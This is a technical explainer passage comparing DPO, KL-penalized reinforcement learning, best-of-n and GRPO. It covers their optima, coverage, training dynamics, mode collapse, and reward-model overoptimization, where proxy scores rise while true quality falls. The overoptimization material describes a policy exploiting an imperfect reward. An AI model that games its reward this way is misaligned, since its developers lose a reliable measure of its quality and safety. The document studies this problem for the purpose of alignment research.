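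The results fit the theory but don't isolate approximation error. Freezing half of a network's layers changes how easily it trains as well as what it can represent, and nobody can check whether either network could have represented its target. The experiment is relevant to safety because the score measures harmlessness, but average scores from a reward model could miss a rare, serious failure.

### When DPO makes the policy worse

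In Shi and colleagues' example, DPO leaves the policy unchanged. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also lower the expected reward, even with unlimited labels, exact optimization and a reference policy that gives every response equally often. A misspecified estimator fits a model that cannot match the process behind the data, so its answer can depend on how often each kind of observation occurs. The paper proves that DPO is misspecified in this way whenever no available policy has an implicit reward that matches the true reward.

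Their example has three responses, Best, Middle and Worst, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The single parameter again shifts weight between two responses, this time Middle and Best, and leaves the weight of Worst unchanged. If nearly all comparisons are between Middle and Worst, DPO raises the weight of Middle, which lowers the weight of Best. The table gives the results at β = 1.

| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
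|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.664 | 0.091 | 0.245 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.481 | 0.205 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| DPO, Middle against Worst only | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.85 |

The last row shows the policy's limit as comparisons other than Middle with Worst become rare. DPO starts to favour Middle over Best once comparisons of Middle with Worst make up about 65% of the data, if the other two pairs are equally common. A real dataset could plausibly be that imbalanced.

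With an accurate reward model, reinforcement learning can't lower the expected reward in this way. The reference policy is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so the best policy must have at least as high an expected reward, even after subtracting its own penalty. This guarantee covers only the average, so a policy with a higher average reward could still give a particular harmful response more often.

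The paper's analysis uses a linear approximation that is accurate when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. The example doesn't need this approximation, because the implicit rewards in this policy class are exactly linear in the parameter apart from a constant, so the reversal occurs at any β.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, does depend on the approximation. For small changes to the policy, any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with the changes the parameters can make has no effect on reinforcement learning. AuxDPO adds a free number to the implicit reward of each training response to absorb that part, and a penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing anything else. In the example, AuxDPO can match all three preference probabilities, whatever their proportions in the data. At β = 1, it then gives Best a probability of 0.506, for an expected reward of 1.20. This avoids the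 reversal but is well below the 1.42 from reinforcement learning. The two methods agree only as β becomes large.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law, where it fell from 27.3% to 23.6%. These tests show that AuxDPO helps, but they compare it only with DPO and two DPO variants, so they do not show that it closes the gap with reinforcement learning. They also do not establish that misspecification caused the drops in accuracy under DPO.

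The example suggests a safety risk, though no experiment in the paper measured it. Suppose Best is a clear refusal of a dangerous request, Middle is a vague partial answer, and Worst is a complete answer. If most labels compare partial answers with complete ones, DPO on a limited model could make refusals rarer than they were before training, even though every label is correct and raters prefer refusal to both alternatives. A larger policy or a more balanced set of comparisons would reduce the risk.

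### Learning a simple reward from few labels

Even if both networks can represent their targets, they may need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues argue that DPO has the harder task because a language model writes one token at a time, while a reward model reads the complete response. If the reward depends on whether an answer contains a warning, the reward model only has to recognize one. A policy choosing its first word also has to learn the look-ahead factor that appears in the derivation of the optimal policy, which here depends on how likely each opening is to lead to a warning.

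To measure the difference, they construct a task with two-token responses. Each token has $d$ features, but the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. Let $n$ now be the number of preference pairs, not the number of draws in best-of-n. The error is the average squared difference between the true and estimated reward gaps on those pairs. Leaving out constants, the two error rates are

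$$\text{DPO: } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{sparse reward learning: } \frac{k \ln d}{n}$$

Sparse reward learning restricts the reward model to at most $k$ nonzero weights for the first token. DPO can't use the same restriction, because the look-ahead factor spreads the reward's influence over all $d$ features. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, $k \ln d$ is about 69, so DPO's error is roughly 14 times as large. Shi and colleagues also state a separation between the two resulting policies in penalized reward.

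Finding the best $k$ features means searching over a huge number of combinations. The $\ell_1$ penalty is a practical alternative. It subtracts an amount proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, but its proven bound is weaker, at $\sqrt{k \ln d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, or a million pairs in the example. At 10 million pairs, the formulas give 0.0001 for DPO, 0.000007 for the exact sparse method and 0.0026 for the $\ell_1$ method. The proof therefore establishes an advantage over DPO only for the exact method, which is hard to compute. The $\ell_1$ method may do better in practice than its bound.

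Other assumptions limit the result. In every training response, the second token repeats the first, and both methods start with the correct weights for the second token. Shi and colleagues say the theorems don't extend directly to three or more tokens. If the reward and the policy were both linear in features of the whole response, the two methods would need the same number of labels.

The advantage also depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model with frozen features used 4.2% to 7.5% of them. If 5% of 1,000 features are used, $k \ln d$ is about 345, which reduces the advantage from a factor of 14 to about 3.

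In an experiment with GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled for either overall quality or safety. As the data became scarcer, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label. The result fits the argument about look-ahead but doesn't test the theorem, because neither method used the exact sparse estimator.

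If safety labels are scarce, a separate reward model may therefore learn a simple safety rule sooner, and reinforcement learning or best-of-n could then apply it. This is an inference, because the experiment measured how well each method learned the labels, not how safely the resulting policies behaved. Limiting the reward model to a few features could also do harm, because it would tend to omit a feature that matters only in rare cases, and many safety problems are rare.

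### Judging a response and producing one

Swamy and colleagues give a broader explanation for the success of reinforcement learning. Methods that train on new samples scored by a reward model usually beat methods that train directly on preference labels. This is puzzling because a reward model trained on those labels can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

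One proposed explanation for the advantage of reinforcement learning over DPO is that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. A reader can notice that a summary omits the main point without being able to write a good summary. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will find a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent, and a simple reward may correspond to a complicated policy. This explanation doesn't require the reward model to be the larger or more flexible network. It is also compatible with a shared optimum, because it concerns finite samples and implies that the advantage disappears with unlimited labels.

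To test the idea, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize posts. They used online DPO as the method with new samples, so both sides had the same loss and settings. For each prompt, the online method drew 25 summaries, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. The reward model and the ordinary DPO policy started from the same network and used the same human labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the labels or only a fraction. (Here the reward model supplies the new labels, whereas Shi and colleagues assume that online DPO gets labels that follow the true preferences.)

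Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online method barely improved it, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimization easier. The online method still outperformed ordinary DPO when a single model wrote all the training summaries, so its advantage didn't depend on varied data.

Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty between writing a response and judging one. In one, the models wrote two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. Judging a response then required knowing that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online method gained at most about one percentage point in the first experiment and nothing in the second, as the explanation predicts.

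The results of both tests have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and GPT-4o replaced the human raters. With ROUGE-L, the reward model scores a response without access to the human-written summary, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help, and most theories would then predict no gain. The advantage also stayed constant across dataset sizes instead of declining as predicted, although Swamy and colleagues reply that even the full dataset is far too small for the decline to appear. They claim only that, of the hypotheses they considered, this one has the least evidence against it.

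The effect on safety depends on what the simple rule is. "Never give instructions for a weapon" may be easy to judge but hard to follow for every phrasing of a request, which would favour methods with a reward model. But "long answers with a disclaimer are good" is also simple, and a preference for simple rewards could help a model learn either rule. Swamy and colleagues measured the quality of summaries, not safety.

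### What best-of-n avoids and what it inherits

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so it has no fitting error. In the example with two prompts, the small model can't distinguish the dangerous request from the harmless question, but the reward model can. Best-of-4 refuses the dangerous request 94% of the time and the harmless question 6% of the time. Its penalized reward is 1.416, close to the unrestricted optimum of 1.488, while no setting of the small model's single parameter can exceed 1.120. A model trained to imitate best-of-4 loses this advantage.

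Best-of-n inherits every error in the reward model. In Shi and colleagues' example, a weak reward model gives all three responses, including the bad one, the same score. Best-of-n then chooses at random and, like reinforcement learning, gives the bad response a third of the time, while DPO almost never gives it.

Swamy and colleagues compared three reward models for best-of-n: one that scores the whole response, one that adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, and DPO's implicit reward. Accuracy on unseen preference labels decreased in that order, and the best-of-n win rates ranked the same way as the number of draws grew. The size of the reward model mattered much less than its form. One far smaller than the policy gave nearly the same win rate as one of equal size, which also supports the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write.

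Best-of-n is also limited to the responses it draws. Suppose the reference policy refuses an unusually phrased dangerous request 1% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores refusal one point above compliance. Best-of-16 refuses in 15% of cases and best-of-100 in 63%, because the other sets of draws contain no refusal. The optimum for reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 refuses 99.6% of the time, if the network can represent that policy and training reaches it. These rates are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment. More draws would be more likely to include a refusal, but they would also make it more likely that an error in the reward model determines the answer.

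## Differences from off-policy data and from training dynamics

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so its loss does not directly control the probability of a response that the dataset omits. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy as it trains, so it can correct that probability when such a response appears. But a run may stop before it reaches the optimum, and the policy then depends on the path training took. Some current recipes also change the objective, so they would not reach the reward-tilted distribution even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

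### DPO's blind spot

In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, and every policy that makes B about 1.63 times as likely as A minimizes it. The table gives three such policies and their penalized rewards if C is good (reward 2) and if C is harmful (reward −3).

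| A | B | C | DPO loss | Penalized reward, C good | Penalized reward, C harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.620 | 0 | 0.582 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 0.582 | 1.027 | −1.618 |
| 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.990 | 0.582 | 0.445 | −4.505 |

More labels for A and B would not distinguish between these policies. The network's structure and starting point determine which one training reaches. If each response had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise B's score and lower A's by the same amount, and C's probability would stay at about 0.20. In a real network the responses share weights, so training on A and B also changes C's probability.

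*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) gives an example in which this sharing helps. Three responses start out equally likely, and the features of the middle one lie halfway between those of the other two. Suppose rewards rise by one point from each response to the next, and the dataset compares only the middle response with the worst. At β = 1, DPO lowers the probability of the worst response from 0.333 to 0.090 and that of the middle one to 0.245, while the best response, which never appears in the data, rises to 0.665. DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones, and Liu and colleagues found that it lowered token probabilities in general. The extrapolation is useful here only because the reward follows the same features, and the same update would also double the probability of the unseen response if it were harmful.

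Reinforcement learning starts by sampling C a fifth of the time. Whenever C appears, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. A reward model trained only on A and B has no labels for C either, so its score is a guess. The penalty limits the effect of a wrong guess. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.99 only if the reward model scores it at about 6.5. Best-of-n relies on the same guess, but can make C at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

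### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues turn this difference into a theorem. They assume that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy, and they measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy can raise a response's probability:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage requires one finite $C$ to work for every policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is below some limit, so the local constant is never larger than the global one. Let $e$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For DPO, this is the error of the implicit reward. Leaving out constant factors, the shortfall in penalized reward is at most

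$$\text{DPO: } C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{e} \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{e}$$

DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives two equally good responses a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. If DPO learns implicit rewards that are only 0.01 too low for the first two, then at β = 1 their probabilities sum to 0.99, and the remaining 1% goes to the third response. The learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so its penalized reward is minus infinity.

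Reinforcement learning avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The closed form then implies that the optimal policy raises the log probability of any response by at most $2R/\beta$, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is also at most $2R/\beta$. DPO's implicit rewards have no such limit on responses outside the data. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning with an unbounded reward model could fail as DPO does, but they consider it reasonable to assume bounded rewards because developers routinely clip or normalize them.

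The theorem shows that some policy with an accurate implicit reward fails, but it doesn't show that DPO training would find that policy. The loss is also infinite only if the third response has a reference probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a billion, giving the response 1% of the time would add only about 0.15 nats to the divergence, and the damage would depend mainly on how bad the response was. The guarantee for reinforcement learning can also be very weak. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the limit on divergence is 20 nats, and Song and colleagues calculate that a policy this far from the reference could give one response half the time, making it $e^{40}$ times as likely as under the reference. The result shows which method has the stronger guarantee but doesn't predict how large the gap will be in practice.

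### Online and offline training

Online training uses responses from the current policy, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Early papers often treated the two as equivalent because they share an optimum. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and co-authors in which online methods repeatedly outperformed offline ones. After testing several explanations, Tang and co-authors concluded that sampling from the current policy was indispensable. Tajwar and co-authors, also in 2024, favoured combining a DPO-like loss with new samples.

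However, a method can be called "online" whether the policy samples new responses for a reward model to score, for people to label, or only for measuring KL divergence. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses new samples only for the last purpose. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabelled responses from the current policy. In the example with only A–B pairs, a weak penalty selects the policy that gives C a probability of about 0.22. This keeps C from taking most of the probability, but HyPO can't identify C as the best response because no labelled pair includes it.

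They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using the same preference data for both methods and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had no more information about preferences than DPO, so its advantage must come from controlling the policy on the policy's own responses. HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, which also scores new responses. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data, DPO drifted further from the reference policy than HyPO did. On general chat, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on the MT-Bench benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left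 it at 8.09.

More recent work supports an advantage for online training, but coverage alone doesn't explain all the results. The summarization experiments by Swamy and co-authors, described in the previous section, linked the advantage to judging a summary being easier than writing one, which coverage alone doesn't predict. Shi and co-authors' example of a limited policy shows that using on-policy data removes one difference between online DPO and reinforcement learning but doesn't make them equivalent. None of the experiments on online training measured how often a rare harmful response appears.

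### Why stopping early differs from choosing a larger β

Training for less time and raising β both keep a policy closer to the reference, and under one idealized learning rule they are the same thing. Suppose each response's log probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the policy's average reward. After time $t$, the policy is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(t\,r(y)\big)$$

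This is the reward tilt with β = $1/t$, so every stopping point belongs to the tilted family. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also studies idealized dynamics in which the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly.

Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path. If every response has its own score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the score of response $y$ changes at the rate

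$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

The extra factor $\pi(y)$ makes the probabilities of common responses change faster. Suppose the reference policy gives a wrong answer half the time, one correct solution 40% of the time and another correct solution 10% of the time. The reward is 1 for either correct solution. The next table shows the policy during exact gradient ascent without a KL penalty, alongside the reward tilt at the same accuracy.

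| Accuracy | Common solution, gradient ascent | Rare solution, gradient ascent | Common solution, tilt | Rare solution, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 88.6% | 0.799 | 0.087 | 0.709 | 0.177 |
| 98.3% | 0.942 | 0.041 | 0.786 | 0.197 |
| 99.8% | 0.982 | 0.016 | 0.798 | 0.200 |

The tilt keeps the common solution four times as likely as the rare one. Gradient ascent raises this ratio to 9, 23 and then 61, even though the two solutions have equal rewards and the calculation has no sampling noise. With a KL penalty and enough time, exact gradient ascent would bring the ratio back to 4. But at β = 0.001, when the ratio is 23, the penalty gives the rare solution an advantage of only 0.001 × ln(23/4), or about 0.0018 units of reward.

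For the running example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the same calculation gives policies close to the tilted family. When expected reward reaches 1.35, gradient ascent gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, nearly the same as the tilt at β = 1. How much early stopping matters therefore depends on how unequal the starting probabilities are.

### How sampling favours responses already found

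A real training run estimates the gradient from a small number of responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse what happens when $K$ responses to a prompt share one update and every correct response gets the same positive weight, called its advantage. A solution with probability $\pi(y)$ appears $K\pi(y)$ times on average, so its expected contribution to the update is proportional to its current probability. The expected change in the log ratio between two correct solutions is

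$$\eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct response. If the first solution is more common, the gap grows, which makes that solution even more common in the next sample.

Once a solution's probability is much lower than $1/K$, most updates don't include it. With $K = 16$ and a probability of 0.001, the solution appears in only 1.6% of groups. Updates from the other groups raise the probability of competing solutions, and normalization lowers the rare solution's probability further. Lochab and colleagues call this pruning irreversible. That is a little too strong, since the solution would still appear in about one in 63 groups, but a training run may never use the same prompt that many times.

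Their toy experiment uses a policy whose probabilities they can observe exactly, with three correct outputs and many wrong ones. Training concentrates nearly all the probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs start equally likely, random differences in the first samples determine which correct output the policy collapses onto. The experiment confirms the mechanism for outputs that don't share weights. In a language model, solutions do share weights, so training on one may also raise the probability of others that use similar steps.

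### Clipping, KL estimates and a moving reference

PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares several responses to the same prompt, limit each update by clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, the gradient for a good response becomes zero once its probability exceeds 1.2 times what it was when the policy sampled it. In one round, a response can go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but a response at 0.001 can only reach 0.0012. Even if every round included the rare response, it would need about 35 rounds to reach 0.5. Practical implementations usually apply the limit to individual tokens. Clipping therefore slows the rise of rare good responses, though with small enough steps it has little effect on the policy that training would eventually reach.

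The estimate of the KL penalty can change the destination itself. In GRPO, the training program computes the following quantity for each sampled response:

$$D(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

Averaged over responses from the current policy, $D$ equals the policy's KL divergence from the reference. But $D$ is differentiated with the sampled responses held fixed, so the gradient omits the policy's effect on which responses are sampled. The resulting push on a response's log probability is proportional to $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, while the correct push is proportional to $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If a response has become 10,000 times as common as it was under the reference policy, the first expression is almost 1 and the correct one is 9.2. If it has become 100 times rarer, the values are −99 and −4.6. GRPO's penalty is therefore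 weak when a new response becomes dominant and very strong when an old one becomes rare.

On average, this is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the log ratio averaged under the reference policy. (Papers disagree about which order to call "reverse".) *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* derives the optimum for a penalty in that order:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

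The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. For A, B and C at β = 1, the optimum is 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566, fairly close to the reward tilt. At β = 0.1, the optimum still gives A a probability of 2.5%, whereas the tilt gives it about five in a billion. If A were a harmful response that the reward model scored correctly, a seemingly minor choice of estimator would make it millions of times as common. Developers can avoid the discrepancy by subtracting β times the log ratio from each response's reward, which gives the correct gradient.

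Some developers also replace the reference policy during training. If a policy reaches the optimum for β = 1, becomes the new reference and trains again with the same reward, the second optimum multiplies the original probabilities by exp(reward) twice, which is the tilt with β = 0.5. After $k$ such rounds, the policy is the tilt with β = $1/k$, so the penalty no longer sets a fixed limit on the distance from the original policy. In the example, the second-round policy has a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats from its own reference but 0.92 nats from the original policy, so measuring divergence only from the current reference would miss most of the movement.

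Penalizing divergence from several references at once also changes the target. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy then tilts a weighted geometric mean of the references. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.0002, the unnormalized mean is about 0.006, so a low probability under one reference can greatly reduce the response's probability under the optimal policy.

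### Two causes of mode collapse

A policy that nearly always gives one answer may have reached its optimum, which is very narrow when β is small. Collapse caused by training instead moves the policy away from the optimum, which may be more varied.

For any positive β, the optimal policy is unique and keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as the reference policy. It therefore can't explain why runs that differ only in their random seed settle on different answers, or why one of two equally rewarded answers disappears even though the reference policy often gave it.

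*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer the same reward if the format was correct. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the original model. The paper presents this as support for its account of the optimum, which does explain why training did not balance the two answers. But the optimum would keep both answers and still favour 1. The complete collapse, and especially the runs that did not end on 1, therefore suggest that training dynamics also played a part.

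Reversing the order of the KL penalty doesn't solve the first problem, because equally rewarded responses keep their reference proportions under either order. The paper's remedy is the higher reward for rare good responses mentioned earlier. For each response $y$ above a quality threshold, the new reward is that of a common good response $z$ plus a correction:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

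The correction cancels the difference in reference probability. In the experiment with the answers 1 and 2, many runs then produced both nearly equally often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. Without a penalty, outcomes should then appear in proportion to their rewards, and a KL penalty only pulls these proportions toward the reference. Both remedies replace the original target, though the resulting policy may be more useful.

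### Training without a KL penalty

Recipes for reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer and returns 1 or 0. Some of these recipes drop the KL penalty. DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, is one example. Lochab and colleagues also set β to zero in their analysis and experiments.

Without the penalty, every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum reward of 1. In the example with a common and a rare solution, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0 are all optimal. The reward tilt approaches 0.8 and 0.2 as β approaches zero, and so does best-of-n as $n$ grows, if it breaks ties at random. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favors this split, so the starting policy, the samples and the stopping time determine how training divides the probability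 among correct solutions. The shared-optimum result does not apply to such training because the objective no longer has a single optimum.

Lochab and colleagues respond by adding a penalty that favours equal probabilities for all correct responses. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts rose by up to 10 percentage points, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed competitive. The gain suggests that ordinary training had suppressed useful alternatives. However, equal probability is only one possible target, and a developer who wants the clearest correct answer may prefer another.

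### GRPO's different optimum

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, and the training program normalizes their rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean reward is a common way to reduce noise, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective because it removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 0.01. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) study the policies that GRPO training would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping, arguing that small updates rarely reach its limits.

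Take a question with one correct and one wrong answer. Let $q$ be the probability of the correct answer under the reference policy and $p$ its probability after training. At a stationary policy, the pull from the normalized rewards must balance the pull from the penalty. With GRPO's usual penalty, the definitions give

$$\text{groups of two: } p - q = \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{very large groups: } p - q = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\beta}$$

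The solutions for β = 0.1 are very different from the reward tilt.

| Reference probability | Reward for a correct answer | Reward tilt | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | over 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.994 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.922 | 0.994 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

Reducing the reward to a tenth greatly weakens the tilt but has no effect on GRPO. In the last row, GRPO's target makes a one-in-a-million answer common, while the tilt at the same β raises it only to 2%. With very large groups, the correct answer's target probability is above $1/(1+\beta^2)$ for any nonzero reference probability. Training might never reach this target, since only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 would contain a one-in-a-million answer.

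The same mechanism would promote a wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scored slightly above the correct one. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 hardly changes the odds under the reward tilt, but GRPO treats it the same as a margin of 1 if these are the only two answers. GRPO and DPO therefore have different targets at the same β, so a difference in safety between them could persist even with unlimited data and exact optimization.

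Vojnovic and Yun show that two changes together restore the reward-tilted distribution. The first is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and the second is to use a penalty with the same gradient as the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Correcting only the penalty is not enough, and in one of their examples it leaves more than one stationary policy.

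## Measured comparisons of the three methods

In experiments, reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n can all lower true quality when they optimize an imperfect reward too strongly. It is much less clear which method is safest when all three steer the model equally strongly, because the best-controlled experiments measure general quality, and those that measure refusals or harmful answers don't match the methods' strength.

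### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same reference policy, prompts and reward for every method. For DPO, this means training on the preference labels used to train the other methods' reward model. The comparison must also match how strongly the methods steer the outputs, measured by KL divergence from the reference policy or by average proxy reward.

It's best to report both average reward and KL divergence, because together they show how far a policy is from its optimum. By the equation for a hard limit, if a policy has the same KL divergence as a reward tilt but an average reward lower by $g$, it is exactly $g/\beta$ nats from that tilt. In the running example, the tilt at β = 1 has an average reward of 1.350 and a divergence of 0.323 nats, so a policy with the same divergence and an average reward of 1.25 would be 0.1 nats from the tilt.

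Harm has to be measured independently of the proxy reward, because the proxy can't be used to detect its own errors. Testers need about 4,700 responses from each method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% at the usual 5% significance level. Methods that train a policy also need several training runs, because the random seed can change the result.

Even a well-matched experiment can only test the explanation that its design isolates.

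| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n and a reward tilt, for the same reward | The effect of different targets |
| A trained policy and the reward tilt it aims at | The effect of training, including limited data and networks |
| Two training losses on the same preference pairs | The effect of the loss |
| One training loss on two sets of pairs | The effect of the data |

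### Overoptimization with a synthetic true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning in a design that later studies have followed. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-3 model, and tracked the gold score.

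With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$\text{best-of-n: } d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward tilt raises the average by $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$, so we would expect an accurate reward to give a gain proportional to $d$. The term with $b$ describes the loss in reward caused by the proxy's errors. For best-of-n, this loss is proportional to the KL divergence.

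Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the divergence at which the gold score peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | $(a/2b)^2$ | $e^{2(a/b-1)}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak value | 7.4 times the peak value |

Suppose that best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. Its gain would then fall back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. Best-of-n therefore rarely reaches such large divergences in practice, whereas reinforcement learning can reach large divergences by running longer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n$ = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to $n$ = 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the reference policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

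### Why reinforcement learning used more KL divergence

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize the proxy reward. The shared optimum, the reward tilt, has the highest proxy reward possible at a given divergence, so reinforcement learning that reached it would score at least as high on the proxy as best-of-n at the same divergence. Both methods used the same reward model, starting policy and prompts, so the gap must come from how PPO trained the policy.

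One likely reason is that most of the runs had no KL penalty. Without one, the reward tilt isn't the optimal policy, and only the limited number of training steps kept the trained policies near the reference policy. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, the policy earned more proxy reward at the same divergence, as the theory predicts, but its gold score didn't measurably improve. The penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

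"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how strongly different methods have optimized. A policy can move away from the reference without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, for example by changing its punctuation, while a small, targeted change can have a much larger effect.

At equal proxy scores, the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. We would expect similar curves if both methods preserve the reference policy's proportions among responses with the same proxy score. The remaining difference could mean that PPO changed those proportions, or that the two policies' proxy scores had the same average but different spreads. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

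### Where the lost quality comes from

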